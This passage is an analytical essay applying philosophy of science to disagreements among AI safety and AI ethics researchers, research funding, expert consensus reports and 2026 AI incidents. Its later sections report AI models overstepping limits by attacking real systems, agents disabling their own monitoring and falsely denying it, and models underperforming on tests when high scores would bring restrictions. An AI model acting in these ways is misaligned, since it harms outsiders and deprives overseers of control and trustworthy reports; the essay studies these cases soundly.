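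These results are broad partly because the search accepted papers on AI that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". The review also stops in November 2023 and leaves out LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two websites where people worried about extinction do much of their arguing. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge this. They show that a person can work on AI safety without expecting a catastrophe, but not that the people who do expect one are on good terms with those who study bias. They describe the atmosphere as divisive and sometimes unhealthy.

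### Longino's norms applied to the two fields

Co-authorship is a poor measure of whether researchers meet Longino's four norms, which don't require them to write papers together. Two researchers who criticize each other's work in print for twenty years, and sometimes change their minds, meet the norms better than two co-authors who never disagree. Citations would be a better measure, but Roytburg and Miller avoided them because they are hard to interpret. An author may also cite a critic without taking in the criticism.

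The two fields share more publication venues than talk of a split suggests. Over three-quarters of the papers in Roytburg and Miller's sample appeared at general conferences on machine learning or language processing. A newer conference, IASEAI, is meant for both fields, though Roytburg and Miller complain that its call for papers still tends to put them in separate tracks. The online forums are also public, but someone who reads only journals and conference papers can easily miss a criticism posted there.

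**Uptake.** The best-documented case is a criticism of existential risk studies, the wider field that covers AI along with other threats to humanity. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argued that the field's methods were not fit for purpose and might even increase the danger. They objected to what they called the techno-utopian approach, which holds that people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits, that the best future is the one with the greatest total well-being, and that protecting the far future is an overriding moral priority. On this approach, an existential catastrophe is the loss of a vast amount of future value, so it could be a catastrophe if humanity survived comfortably for a million years but never developed its technology any further.

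Cremer and Kemp pointed out that most people don't share these values, although the field claims to speak for humanity. They wanted researchers to study how extinction might happen separately from why it would be bad, to use modern methods of risk assessment, and to bring in a wider range of people. They also wanted the field's policy recommendations to be more democratic. AI ethics researchers raise a similar worry about whose values count in AI safety.

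Some readers replied that anyone who thinks that most of what is valuable lies in the future, and that we have a duty to protect it, can reach the field's conclusions without being a techno-utopian. Others said that people disagree about the size of the risk mainly because they expect different things to happen, not because they define the risk differently. Specialisation was also defended on the grounds that if people who care about the far future are over-represented in this field, people with other values are over-represented in many others, and everyone may gain from the arrangement. This is a fair answer to the complaint about who does the research, but a weaker one to the complaint about policy, because recommendations on existential risk affect people who had no say in them.

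So the criticism did get answers, and some readers supported reforms. But in *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, Cremer wrote that she and her co-author had "lost sleep, time, friends, collaborators, and mentors" over the paper. She said people had argued about whether they should publish it, and whether funders would turn against them and their institutions. This is one side's account, and it doesn't establish that any funder did so.

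Longino also wants beliefs to change. In 2024 the paper reappeared as a chapter in a book on global risk. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, by Beard and Torres in the same book, divides the history of existential risk studies into three waves and describes only the first as built on a techno-utopian worldview. That suggests some change, although Torres is a well-known critic of the older view and had reason to describe it as a passing phase.

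The fields differ most in their public standards. Safety researchers rely on red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Ethics researchers rely on audits of how a deployed system affects people. Ada would count one success in a thousand attempts as a finding, while Ben would want to know how many applicants the software had treated unfairly. The fields also lack a common standard for harms that haven't happened yet, as did the two sides in the adversarial collaboration.

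The charge of distraction is even harder to settle by shared standards, because it concerns what researchers should be trying to achieve. Under Lari's rule, Ben can't call Ada's experiments badly done just because he dislikes their goal. But he can argue that the goal serves people poorly, and Ada must answer him.

Each side doubts that the other has earned its authority. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh mention researchers who question whether the AI safety community contributes anything of its own, and some engineers regard the advice of ethics researchers as too vague to use. Under Longino's norm of tempered equality, researchers shouldn't lose standing because of their discipline. The fears about funding that Cremer describes are more worrying. If critics keep quiet because they depend on the people they would criticise, we can learn less about the evidence from a field's agreement.

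### When it helps to know less

Zollman's models of scientific communication cast doubt on the assumption behind all this, that the two fields would do better if they talked more. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) describes four medical researchers who must choose between an old treatment that everybody understands and a new one that might be better or worse. They put the probability that the new one is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each uses the treatment they think is better, so only the last two learn anything about the new one.

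Suppose the new treatment is in fact better, but both experiments happen to go slightly against it. Each result had a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. When all four hear both results, the odds of the most optimistic researcher become

$$\frac{0.66}{0.34} \times \left(\frac{0.4}{0.6}\right)^2 \approx 0.86$$

which is a probability of 0.46. The other three are now at 0.18, 0.30 and 0.32. Nobody thinks the new treatment is better, so nobody tests it again, and they never discover their mistake. Nobody reasoned badly, and bad luck of this kind would happen 16% of the time. If the optimist had seen only her own result, she would still have been at 0.56 and would have carried on testing.

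Zollman then ran computer simulations of larger groups. Each simulated researcher starts with a random opinion, tests whichever treatment looks better to her, and uses Bayes's theorem to update her opinion on her own results and those of the researchers she is linked to. They repeat this until everyone has gone back to the old treatment or everyone is almost certain that the new one is better. Zollman compared a ring, in which each researcher hears from two neighbours, with a wheel, in which one researcher is also linked to everyone, and a complete network, in which everyone hears from everyone. Groups in the ring settled on the better treatment most often, and groups in the complete network least often. But groups in the complete network were much faster, because encouraging results spread as quickly as discouraging ones.

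The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how Zollman later applied this idea to stomach ulcers. If the theory that acid caused ulcers had spread more slowly, more doctors might have kept looking for bacteria. It is also arguable that fast communication was not to blame in that episode, and that real examples of the effect are hard to find.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor reran Zollman's simulations with different success rates and group sizes (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017). In Zollman's version, the old treatment succeeded 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. With ten researchers who each ran 1,000 trials a round, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the new treatment succeeded 51% of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5%. The ring also hardly helped larger groups. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the ring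 always found the better treatment and the complete network found it 99.12% of the time, but the ring took 1,977 rounds on average and the complete network took 20.

The effect therefore matters only when researchers are few, data are scarce and theories are hard to tell apart. Rosenstock and colleagues add that even then there are better remedies than limiting what researchers learn from one another. Some researchers can keep testing an unpopular theory out of stubbornness or curiosity, or the community can demand more data before it drops one. They also cite a model in which well-connected groups did better when some members only wanted to convert everyone to their own view. In a later review, *Beliefs and Social Networks*, Zollman (2025) agrees that no simple rule links networks to true beliefs. He finds that variety helps with hard problems, but that some ways of preserving it can slow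 agreement or polarise a community.

Research on catastrophic risk meets some of these conditions, since data are scarce and it is hard to tell which theory is right. But AI safety and AI ethics are a poor match for Zollman's ring. The researchers in his model all try to answer the same question, whereas Ada and Ben mostly work on different ones. His results also favoured groups in which a person's contacts had few links to one another, but these are two close-knit communities joined by a few people. The separation probably protects each field from the other's fashions, though a fashion or misleading result could still spread through the field where it began.

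### Why the split has lasted

The split is weaker evidence against rationalism than the forecasters' failure to agree, because the forecasters were answering the same question, while a person can accept everything that ethics researchers have found about bias and still decide to study loss of control. The rationalist has more trouble where the two fields do answer the same question, such as whether a long theoretical argument is reason enough to take a danger seriously. An Edinburgh sociologist can explain both answers by the disciplines in which each group learned what a good argument looks like. Solomon would also expect training to matter, but Roytburg and Miller did not record the researchers' training, so their data can't confirm this.

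Kitcher could see the split as a useful division of labour, much as the readers who defended specialisation did. But his chemists all benefit as soon as one of them finds the molecule's structure, whereas Ada and Ben benefit from each other's work only if they read it and can judge it.

Longino would expect a lack of shared venues or shared standards to prolong a dispute. Safety and ethics researchers already share most of their conferences, so a lack of shared venues can't be the main cause here. Their different standards seem to explain more. Roytburg and Miller propose joint conference sessions and shared benchmarks, such as a test that a model passes only if it both resists jailbreaking and treats different groups fairly. If Longino's account is right, the shared benchmarks should do more than the joint sessions to bring the fields together.

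## How effort is divided among approaches to AI safety

Researchers who agree that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe must still choose how to help prevent one. Some work on interpretability, examining a model's internal workings to learn how it produces its answers. Others test what models can do, or design ways to supervise and contain models that might misbehave. A few work on theory, such as the mathematics of goal-seeking systems. Kitcher and Solomon both judge a community partly by how it divides its effort, so their accounts should apply to AI safety research.

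### Researchers and money

In September 2025 roughly 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety, and about 500 more worked on policy, advocacy and other non-technical matters. The technical researchers divided roughly like this:

| Approach | Full-time researchers |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | 120 |
| Evaluations (tests of what models can and will do) | 100 |
| General safety of language models | 80 |
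| Safety of systems that learn by trial and error | 30 |
| Control and monitoring | 15 |
| Theory | 12 |
| Mixed or other | 250 |

About 130 of them worked at universities, 90 at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, and 50 at the British government's AI Security Institute. Most of the others worked for non-profits and small companies.

These numbers are educated guesses based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications. Each organisation is counted under a single approach, so all 40 of Anthropic's safety researchers count as interpretability researchers, although the company also has teams working on alignment and oversight. If half of those 40 belong under control and monitoring, the figure for that row should be 35 instead of 15. The numbers also leave out many Chinese groups and people who do safety research under another name, so the true total may be 1.5 times as large,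 or even double. Training fellowships were expecting 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, so the field may already be quite different.

Money is harder to compare. In 2025 Open Philanthropy invited applications for work on evaluating AI capabilities, with typical grants of \$200,000 to \$5 million. *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio 2026) reports that in October 2026 Canada and Germany committed more than \$200 million to LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, founded to build AI that is safe by design. That would pay for at least 40 grants at the top of Open Philanthropy's typical range.

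Inside companies, computing power matters as well as money, and an announced budget is weak evidence of where the effort went. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on how to control superhuman AI. The team received only 1% or 2%, according to a New Yorker investigation summarised by Tech Brew. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the magazine that the company would still run safety projects, "or at least safety-adjacent projects".

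### What Kitcher's model would need to know

We can use Kitcher's formula for the best division in reverse, to ask what would make the current one right. Interpretability has about 108 more people than theory. If each additional person adds less than the one before, as in Kitcher's first example, this difference is ideal when

$$\frac{p_{\text{interpretability}}}{p_{\text{theory}}} = e^{108k}$$

where $p$ is again an approach's promise and $k$ is how quickly it responds to extra people. If it takes 100 people to reach 63% of an approach's promise, $k$ is 0.01, and interpretability should be about three times as promising as theory. If ten people are enough, $k$ is 0.1, and interpretability should be about 50,000 times as promising. Nobody knows $k$ for either approach, so we can't tell whether the division is sensible or absurd.

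The model also needs a definition of success. A chemist who finds the structure of a molecule can show it to other chemists, but a safety researcher can't yet show that a method will work on an AI far more capable than any that exists. And the model treats methods as rivals, although progress on one could make another more likely to succeed. For example, an interpretability tool might help people supervise an AI.

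Unlike Kitcher's chemists, who seek a prize, AI safety researchers mostly get paid whether or not their approach works. Self-interest will therefore lead them to neglected approaches only if someone pays them for that work.

### How newcomers reach the field

Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied how people concerned about existential risk built a research field. They looked at web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, and argued that these activities reinforce one another. They imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads books like *Superintelligence* and finds the forums. She takes a job at a company that builds language models, and in her spare time reads safety papers posted on the same forums. The same community has influenced her career, her reading and her view of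 which problems matter.

Money helped the field grow. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried committed large sums to it through the FTX Future Fund, which closed after his exchange went bankrupt. The field survived, which is some evidence that it did not depend on a single donor, although other funders were still supporting it.

Ahmed and colleagues describe plausible causes of belief, but most research fields have mentors, prizes and places to talk. To find out how much these affect beliefs in AI safety, we would need to compare people who received the career advice with similar people who did not. More of this activity may happen outside universities in AI safety than in older fields. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that by building their own intellectual ecosystem, safety researchers avoided academia's problems but perhaps lost some of its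 strengths. A newcomer whose friends, employer and funder all belong to the same community has fewer people to tell her that her approach won't work.

### Leaving the companies

Jacob Coxon spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, before he resigned in September 2026. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Coxon said neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff did not understand how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff did but kept racing because they thought no rival would be as responsible.

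Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), though he still owned shares in OpenAI. Giving up the shares is good evidence that he meant what he said, but it doesn't show that he was right. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but was worried about what the pressure to race would do in the future.

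Two senior researchers at Anthropic publicly supported some of his claims and stayed at the company. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads a team on oversight, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Senior employees presumably have more equity, so if equity made people play down the danger, we would expect them to be less concerned. But Marks was giving his own impression, and the most worried people may have joined early and risen to senior positions.

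Coxon and Hubinger seem to disagree less about the size of the risk than about whether a worried person should work at an AI company. A salary may have more influence on views on the second question. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) describes how safety researchers at these companies reason that if they stop, less conscientious people will take their place, and if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm. The claim that less conscientious people would replace them is convenient for anyone who wants to keep a well-paid job, so it should be checked carefully, though it may still be true. Benton left Anthropic to join the testing organisation METR.

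David Robinson, who led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned soon afterwards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his complaint that OpenAI's reliance on trial and error "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures grow as systems become more capable. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he wanted the rigour of a nuclear plant. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Even if Robinson and his former managers agreed about every past incident, they could still disagree about how many failures are acceptable while a company learns.

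Nolan reports that executives at both companies say more powerful models usually follow people's intentions better, so safety and capability need not conflict. They also hope that such models will work out how to make later ones safe. They admit that the consequences can be worse when a more powerful model goes wrong. Both companies had also paused training to investigate unauthorised actions by their models.

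In October 2026 Bengio asked employees who put safety first to leave the leading AI companies. He thinks their safety work isn't slowing the race enough, though he grants that insiders have information and resources that the public lacks. He also says that "motivated reasoning" led him to minimise colleagues' warnings for years, until ChatGPT changed his mind. He loved his work and couldn't face the idea that it might do harm.

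Bengio's story illustrates that attachment to one's research can matter as much as money. But someone who has changed sides may find it easier to blame their old opinion on bias than to admit it was reasonable at the time. Bengio also has interests now, because LawZero needs staff, and he tells readers that it lacks "time, and people like you". The symmetry rule requires us to look for the causes of his present view as carefully as he looks for the causes of his old one.

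These departures don't show the shared change of mind that Kitcher would expect if the dispute were ending. Coxon and Benton blame competition, while Robinson blames trial and error. Of the four, only Bengio describes changing his mind about the risk itself, and he did so years earlier.

### Decision vectors for two approaches

Solomon would ask what draws people to one approach over another. Likely influences include salaries and equity, access to the most advanced models, funders' priorities, and prestige. The table sorts some possible influences on interpretability and theory, and its entries are hypotheses to check.

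| Approach | Likely empirical vectors | Likely non-empirical vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Direct experience of results on real models; attachment to one's own findings | Company salaries and equity; prestige of leading companies; funders' priorities |
| Theory | Predictions that capable systems would pursue sub-goals nobody gave them | Liking for elegant mathematics; respect for the field's early writers |

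The table omits access to advanced models because it fits in both columns. A researcher who can examine a new model sees results firsthand, as geologists in the southern hemisphere did. But a company decides who gets access, and it may prefer projects that help it sell the model.

Theory's empirical successes are also disputable. Marks pointed out that models from several developers had hacked their way out of test environments and into real companies without being asked. A theorist could count this as a successful prediction. An engineer could reply that a system trained to complete tasks will sometimes cut corners, and that nobody needs a theory of superintelligence to expect that.

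Salaries may not favour an approach directly. Someone might join Anthropic for the pay and work on interpretability because the company had a vacancy in that area. In that case the company chose the approach, and explaining its choice would require knowing what influenced its managers. Solomon's vectors describe influences on a scientist's choice, so they explain less when an employer makes the choice.

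### Do safety researchers agree about good research?

Both accounts assume that people can tell, at least roughly, which research is promising. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, measured how far AI safety researchers agree about this, in order to test whether AI models can judge research proposals. Their procedure had four steps:

1. They used the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 proposals in answer to 45 research questions, most of which the model had worked out from proposals by human researchers.
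2. They recruited ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. Four of them read the proposals for each question, scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and stated how confident they were.
3. The four then split into two pairs. Each pair discussed its disagreements, and each person revised their scores.
4. Baig and colleagues compared each person's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair.

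People agreed with members of the other pair 53% of the time before the discussions and 49% afterwards, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. Agreement rose only among strongly confident judgments, from 59% to 68%, and the 68% comes from just 65 comparisons.

For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart, and treated that researcher's preference as the correct answer. They estimate that other researchers would agree with that preference 77% of the time, compared with 60% for the best AI model.

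The 77% therefore applies to choices that at least one person found easy. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that each researcher independently picks it with probability $a$. Two researchers then agree with probability

$$a^2 + (1-a)^2$$

This equals 0.77 when $a$ is about 0.87, so researchers would share a fairly good standard for the easy choices. The original 53% corresponds to an $a$ of about 0.62, but it is close enough to 50% that researchers may have had no shared standard.

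The researchers might have agreed more if they had had more time, since they had about six minutes to read and score each proposal and another four to discuss it. But they all came from one fellowship and one research centre, and a more varied group might have agreed even less. The proposals were also all for short, experimental projects, while people choosing between interpretability and theory would have to compare much less similar things.

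Baig and colleagues used an AI model to sort the reasons for disagreement. In 37% of cases, somebody had misread the proposal or didn't know about earlier research, or the text or its link to the question was unclear. Another 23% came from different expectations, for example about how future AIs will behave. In 21%, people gave different weight to importance, novelty and the chance of making progress. Longino would see the different expectations as background assumptions and the different weights as a lack of shared standards. Discussion can quickly clear up a misreading, but disagreements over expectations or weights may need new evidence or a long argument about what the field is for.

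### Advice for funders

Kitcher's model suggests that it is more useful for funders and reviewers to ask where one more person would add the most than to ask which approach is best. The model can't be used to calculate how many people should work on theory.

*TASTE* suggests a way to spread effort without knowing $p$ or $k$. A funder could give several reviewers separate budgets. If their judgments differ as much as those of the ten researchers, they will support a variety of projects. The funder could first give money to proposals that all the reviewers like. With a single reviewer, one person's expectations and mistakes would affect the whole field.

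Solomon would advise the funder to check whether an approach is small for reasons unrelated to its results. Rolin and Wray object that officials can't identify such reasons, but pay and grants are easier to identify than pride or ideology. Coxon's vesting date was easy to establish once a reporter asked, though it is much harder to know how far equity influences anyone's choice of research. The funder could learn more about this by paying for independent researchers to have the same access to advanced models as company staff. If the two groups then chose similar projects, access probably mattered more than the employer. If they chose different ones, salaries or managers' preferences may be the reason, and the funder would learn which projects the companies tend to neglect.

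A simpler explanation than either account is that people do whatever serves their interests. This works fairly well for the computing power that OpenAI promised its safety team, since a company in a race has an obvious reason to use its computers for new products. It works less well for individual beliefs. The ten researchers in *TASTE* had similar jobs and no obvious stake in which proposal won, yet they agreed only slightly more often than expected by chance.

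An explanation based on self-interest can also fit almost any opinion about AI risk. Employees of AI companies who play down the danger may be protecting the value of their shares, while those who say that AI could kill everyone may be advertising how powerful their product is. Coxon tried to answer that second suspicion by writing that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". To test the explanation, we would have to first predict whether owning more equity should raise or lower a person's estimate of the risk, and then ask employees how much equity they own and how large they think the risk is.

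## The search for a scientific consensus on AI risk

Politicians rarely have time to compare theories of AI risk, so they ask what scientists agree on. After a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, governments backed a regular report on that question. Two years later, campaigners called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it will be safe. How much the report or the proposed ban can achieve depends on what counts as a scientific consensus.

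### Writing the International AI Safety Report

Yoshua Bengio chaired the *International AI Safety Report*, which had an interim edition in May 2024 and full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. Ninety-six experts contributed to the first full edition (Bengio, 2025). Thirty countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD nominated an advisory panel, but the independent experts who wrote the report had full discretion over what it said.

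Outside specialists read early drafts of the second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). A combined draft then went to the panel, to a group of senior advisers, and to reviewers from companies and civil society, and the writers decided which comments to accept. The reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, whose products the report assesses. The interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), had excluded companies to avoid conflicts of interest.

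The senior advisers hold very different opinions. In 2026 they included Stuart Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who both take the risk of extinction seriously. They also included Arvind Narayanan, who argues that AI is a normal technology, and Thomas Dietterich, who had refused to answer AI Impacts' survey because of its framing. The panel may have become less representative in one respect, because an American official sat on it in 2025 but the United States is not among the countries named in the 2026 edition.

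Panel members who still disagreed with the text of the interim edition could have their objections printed at the end. Only Ciarán Seoighe of Ireland did so. He found the tone excessively negative and wanted more about education, democracy and human rights. The contents pages of the two later editions list no annex of objections. These editions mostly report disagreement in the text, with phrases like "some experts" and "others". A minister can learn from these phrases that experts disagree, but not whether they are split 50 to 50 or 95 to 5.

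### Agreement about the present

The editions discuss AI risk mainly as loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people can regain it only at extreme cost or not at all. In 2025 Bengio reported a broad consensus that the AI systems of the time could not cause this. Experts disagreed greatly about the next several years. Some thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others saw a modest chance that deserved attention because the harm would be so severe.

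Bengio and colleagues trace the disagreement to how capable AI systems will become, whether they will tend to use their abilities against people's wishes, and where people will deploy them. Sceptics argue that AI will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio noted in the interim edition that researchers have no agreed method for estimating the probability, which makes the dispute hard to resolve.

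Solomon distrusts official attempts to produce a consensus. In *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, Miller summarises Solomon's study of conferences at which the American National Institutes of Health asked experts to agree on medical questions. The organisers usually missed the short period when the evidence was strong enough to support agreement but not yet so clear that a conference was unnecessary. The International AI Safety Report avoids premature agreement by not claiming that experts agree about the future. Its consensus about the present probably didn't surprise researchers, but it may still have been useful to ministers. Laszlo Kosolosky and Jeroen Van Bouwel defend official consensus-making because it can answer questions on the border between science and policy that researchers wouldn't otherwise take up.

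John Beatty and Alfred Moore suggest a more modest aim, that a community should allow dissent on a theory but agree that it has discussed the theory adequately. The report comes close to this, since its contributors say they still disagree on major questions, but they have put their names to a common description of the dispute.

### A ban that depends on agreement

On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only once a "broad scientific consensus" holds that developers will do it safely and keep the result under control, and once the public strongly supports it. Superintelligence here means AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. More than 50,000 people signed. According to the Center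 for AI Safety, they include five Nobel laureates and the two most cited living scientists.

The signatories read the text differently. One scientist who signed it wrote in Asia Times that it was an unequivocal call for a global ban. Russell, quoted by the institute's Chase Hardin in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), said it was not a ban "in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The difference matters little if scientists could agree on safety within a few years, but a great deal if they might never agree.

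A petition can't establish a consensus, because it doesn't count the people who declined to sign. The institute also published a poll in which 64% of Americans wanted nobody to develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, and 5% supported the current lack of regulation. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. He seems to have counted everyone outside the 5%, including people who only want some regulation and probably people with no opinion.

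Under the Statement, disagreement among scientists also prolongs the ban, whereas it would help the companies if governments acted only once scientists agreed that AI is dangerous. Oreskes's worry about paid dissent could therefore apply in both cases, since a company that had fallen behind might pay for research that kept its rivals waiting. Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann argue more generally that requiring scientists to present a united front before anyone acts can silence legitimate dissent and set a standard that science can't meet.

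### Four tests of one claim

The philosopher Boaz Miller asks when the existence of an agreement gives outsiders a good reason to believe it. People might agree because it serves some other purpose, because they were lucky, or because someone or something misled them all. If we can rule out these explanations, the best remaining one is that they know what they are talking about. He gives three conditions for this:

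1. Social calibration: the researchers mean the same things by their terms and share fundamental background assumptions.
2. Apparent consilience of evidence: the agreement seems to rest on several kinds of evidence from different methods.
3. Social diversity: the people who agree differ in relevant ways, such as their politics and who employs them.

Miller imagines a consensus that passive smoking doesn't cause lung cancer, supported by studies of people, animals and cells. If tobacco companies had paid for all the studies, the conclusion could easily be false, however varied the methods were.

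We can compare his conditions with the other three accounts by applying them all to one claim from the 2026 edition, that the AI systems of the time could not permanently escape human control.

Solomon would accept a consensus on this claim if it had all the empirical successes. Bengio and colleagues report that AI agents lost track of their progress on long tasks and could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power. The claim explains these failures, while the rival claim, that AI could already escape, does not. In some laboratory studies, models disabled simulated oversight or copied what they had been told was their own code. But we would also expect this from systems with only some of the abilities needed to escape. The rival claim therefore has no empirical success of its own, so Solomon would accept the consensus.

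The claim also does well by Kitcher's standard. The argument is that escape would require several abilities at once, over a long period, and that the systems of the time failed at some of them in basic ways. People who expect a catastrophe can accept this argument as easily as people who don't, and Bengio, who is more worried than most, endorsed it.

Longino would be less satisfied. Experts had not agreed which abilities, or how much of each, an AI system would need to escape, so a critic who thought AI was already close to being able to had no public standard by which to show it. Developers also had reasons to keep important information secret, which put critics outside the companies at a disadvantage.

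The agreement easily passes Miller's test of diversity, since Hinton and Narayanan differ about as much as two experts on AI risk can. It does worse on consilience. Much of the evidence came from tests, and models had become better at recognising when they were being tested. In some experiments, models scored lower on tests of their abilities after researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions. If a model hid its abilities in every test, all the results would be wrong in the same direction, and a hundred tests would be little better as evidence than one. Miller calls this kind of agreement epistemically unfortunate.

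So Solomon and Kitcher would accept the consensus, while Longino and Miller would have doubts about it. The claim was probably true, but the doubts were reasonable. The 2026 edition used evidence published before December 2025, and one of its main reasons for the claim was that agents could not yet work independently for long. During 2026 Anthropic disclosed incidents in which its models had pursued a single task for 10 to 34 hours. Solomon's and Kitcher's tests assess the evidence at one moment, so they do not show how soon a consensus about "current" systems will need new evidence.

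The accounts also disagree about when the Statement's ban could end. Until somebody builds a superintelligence, a safety method can succeed only on weaker systems, and a theory that the method will later fail can explain those successes equally well, so on Solomon's rule the ban might never end. Kitcher would let it end if a new argument for safety won over the strongest doubters. For Longino, it would depend on which critics deserve an answer. Alvin Goldman has objected that her norms are either too strict or too permissive. A strict reading would let a few stubborn critics prolong the ban indefinitely, while a permissive one would let a company's researchers start their own journal, criticise one another in it and declare a consensus. Miller's diversity condition rules out the second outcome, because those researchers would all have the same employer.

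### AI agents in real systems

In September 2026 Anthropic published its assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a faulty setup had left them connected. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 real systems installed it.

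Anthropic's first account of three of the incidents, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, came out in July 2026. At the time, Anthropic considered them closer to operational failures because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It has since withdrawn this reading, saying that it relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

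Anthropic's researchers re-ran Mythos 5 from various points in the incident after changing the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model mentioned possible harm more often but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of the model that saw the same computer output without the earlier context were much more likely to interpret it as coming from a real system. The company concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured continuing its task, and that it had been reckless. It found no attempt at concealment in any of the incidents, and no goal beyond the assigned task.

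We can test directly whether evidence explains a conclusion by changing the evidence. If the conclusion stays the same, something else must be helping to produce it. Historians can't run this test on the geologists who rejected continental drift.

In October, OpenAI reported two cases of AI agents disabling their own monitoring. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes how one agent turned off automatic security alerts during a repair. It had earlier been told not to send messages while searching a workplace chat system, and it treated this as a reason to stop the alerts. Another agent removed its monitor while moving a program, then falsely told the user that it had not. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation yet. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*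 (2026) reports that the company had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. It had not determined whether the agents were following instructions too eagerly or tended to evade monitoring.

Anthropic used the harsher word, "misaligned", for models that had concealed nothing, while OpenAI considered a benign explanation for cases that included a false denial. Anthropic's models also harmed outsiders, whereas OpenAI's agents were working inside the company, but the companies still seem to lack a common standard for what counts as a warning sign. Commercial interest doesn't explain Anthropic's reading very well, because the company moved from a milder account to a harsher one. But Anthropic also cites the incidents to support slowing the development of the most advanced AI, so it has a policy to defend as well as a product. An outside judgment would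 help, and Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate with wide access to its records and staff.

### What the sceptics can say

The sceptics' two general arguments suggest how they would interpret these incidents. Those who doubt that AI will ever have the abilities needed to escape can point out that people had told the Claude models to carry out a cyberattack. Anthropic itself believes that nothing would have happened if the exercises had been properly isolated. Ben would still consider an AI that attacks the wrong target a tool, though a dangerous one.

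The argument that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour has weaker support. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably catch this kind of behaviour in tests. But a different type, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to treat the target as simulated. OpenAI's agents had also interfered with the monitoring itself.

Ada and Ben could also choose different numbers from the same investigation. Anthropic searched about 481 million records and found seven runs that belonged to the four incidents, or roughly one in 70 million. But when its researchers built a simulated exercise with similar temptations, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The first number is low partly because most of the recorded runs offered no opportunity to act similarly, and the second is high because the researchers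 designed the situation to provoke the behaviour. Neither number measures how often a model will meet such a situation in ordinary use.

During the worst incident, Mythos 5 also looked for money to pay for a phone number it needed for its task. Ada could count this as a success for instrumental convergence, and Ben as an ordinary step in the task. To win this point, Ada would have to predict something Ben considers unlikely and publish the prediction beforehand, as the forecasters did in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

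### Forecasting something that has never happened

Evan Hubinger, who puts the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, considers current models low-risk. These opinions are consistent. Using the three questions from the 2026 edition, we can write the probability of a catastrophe as

$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = P(C) \times P(M \mid C) \times P(D \mid C, M)$$

Here $C$ means that AI becomes capable enough to escape human control, $M$ that it tends to use its abilities against people's wishes, and $D$ that people deploy it where it can do irreversible harm and it does that harm. For current models, the first factor is close to zero, so the product is too, however badly the models behave. For the next decade, Ada might choose 0.7, 0.4 and 0.4, which gives 11%. Ben might choose 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, which gives 0.1%.

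The 2026 incidents are relevant mainly to the second factor. If Ada raised her value for it to 0.6 in response and Ben raised his to 0.3, her estimate of the probability of catastrophe would rise to 17% and his to only 0.3%. Ben's estimate would have tripled, but he would still think a catastrophe very unlikely.

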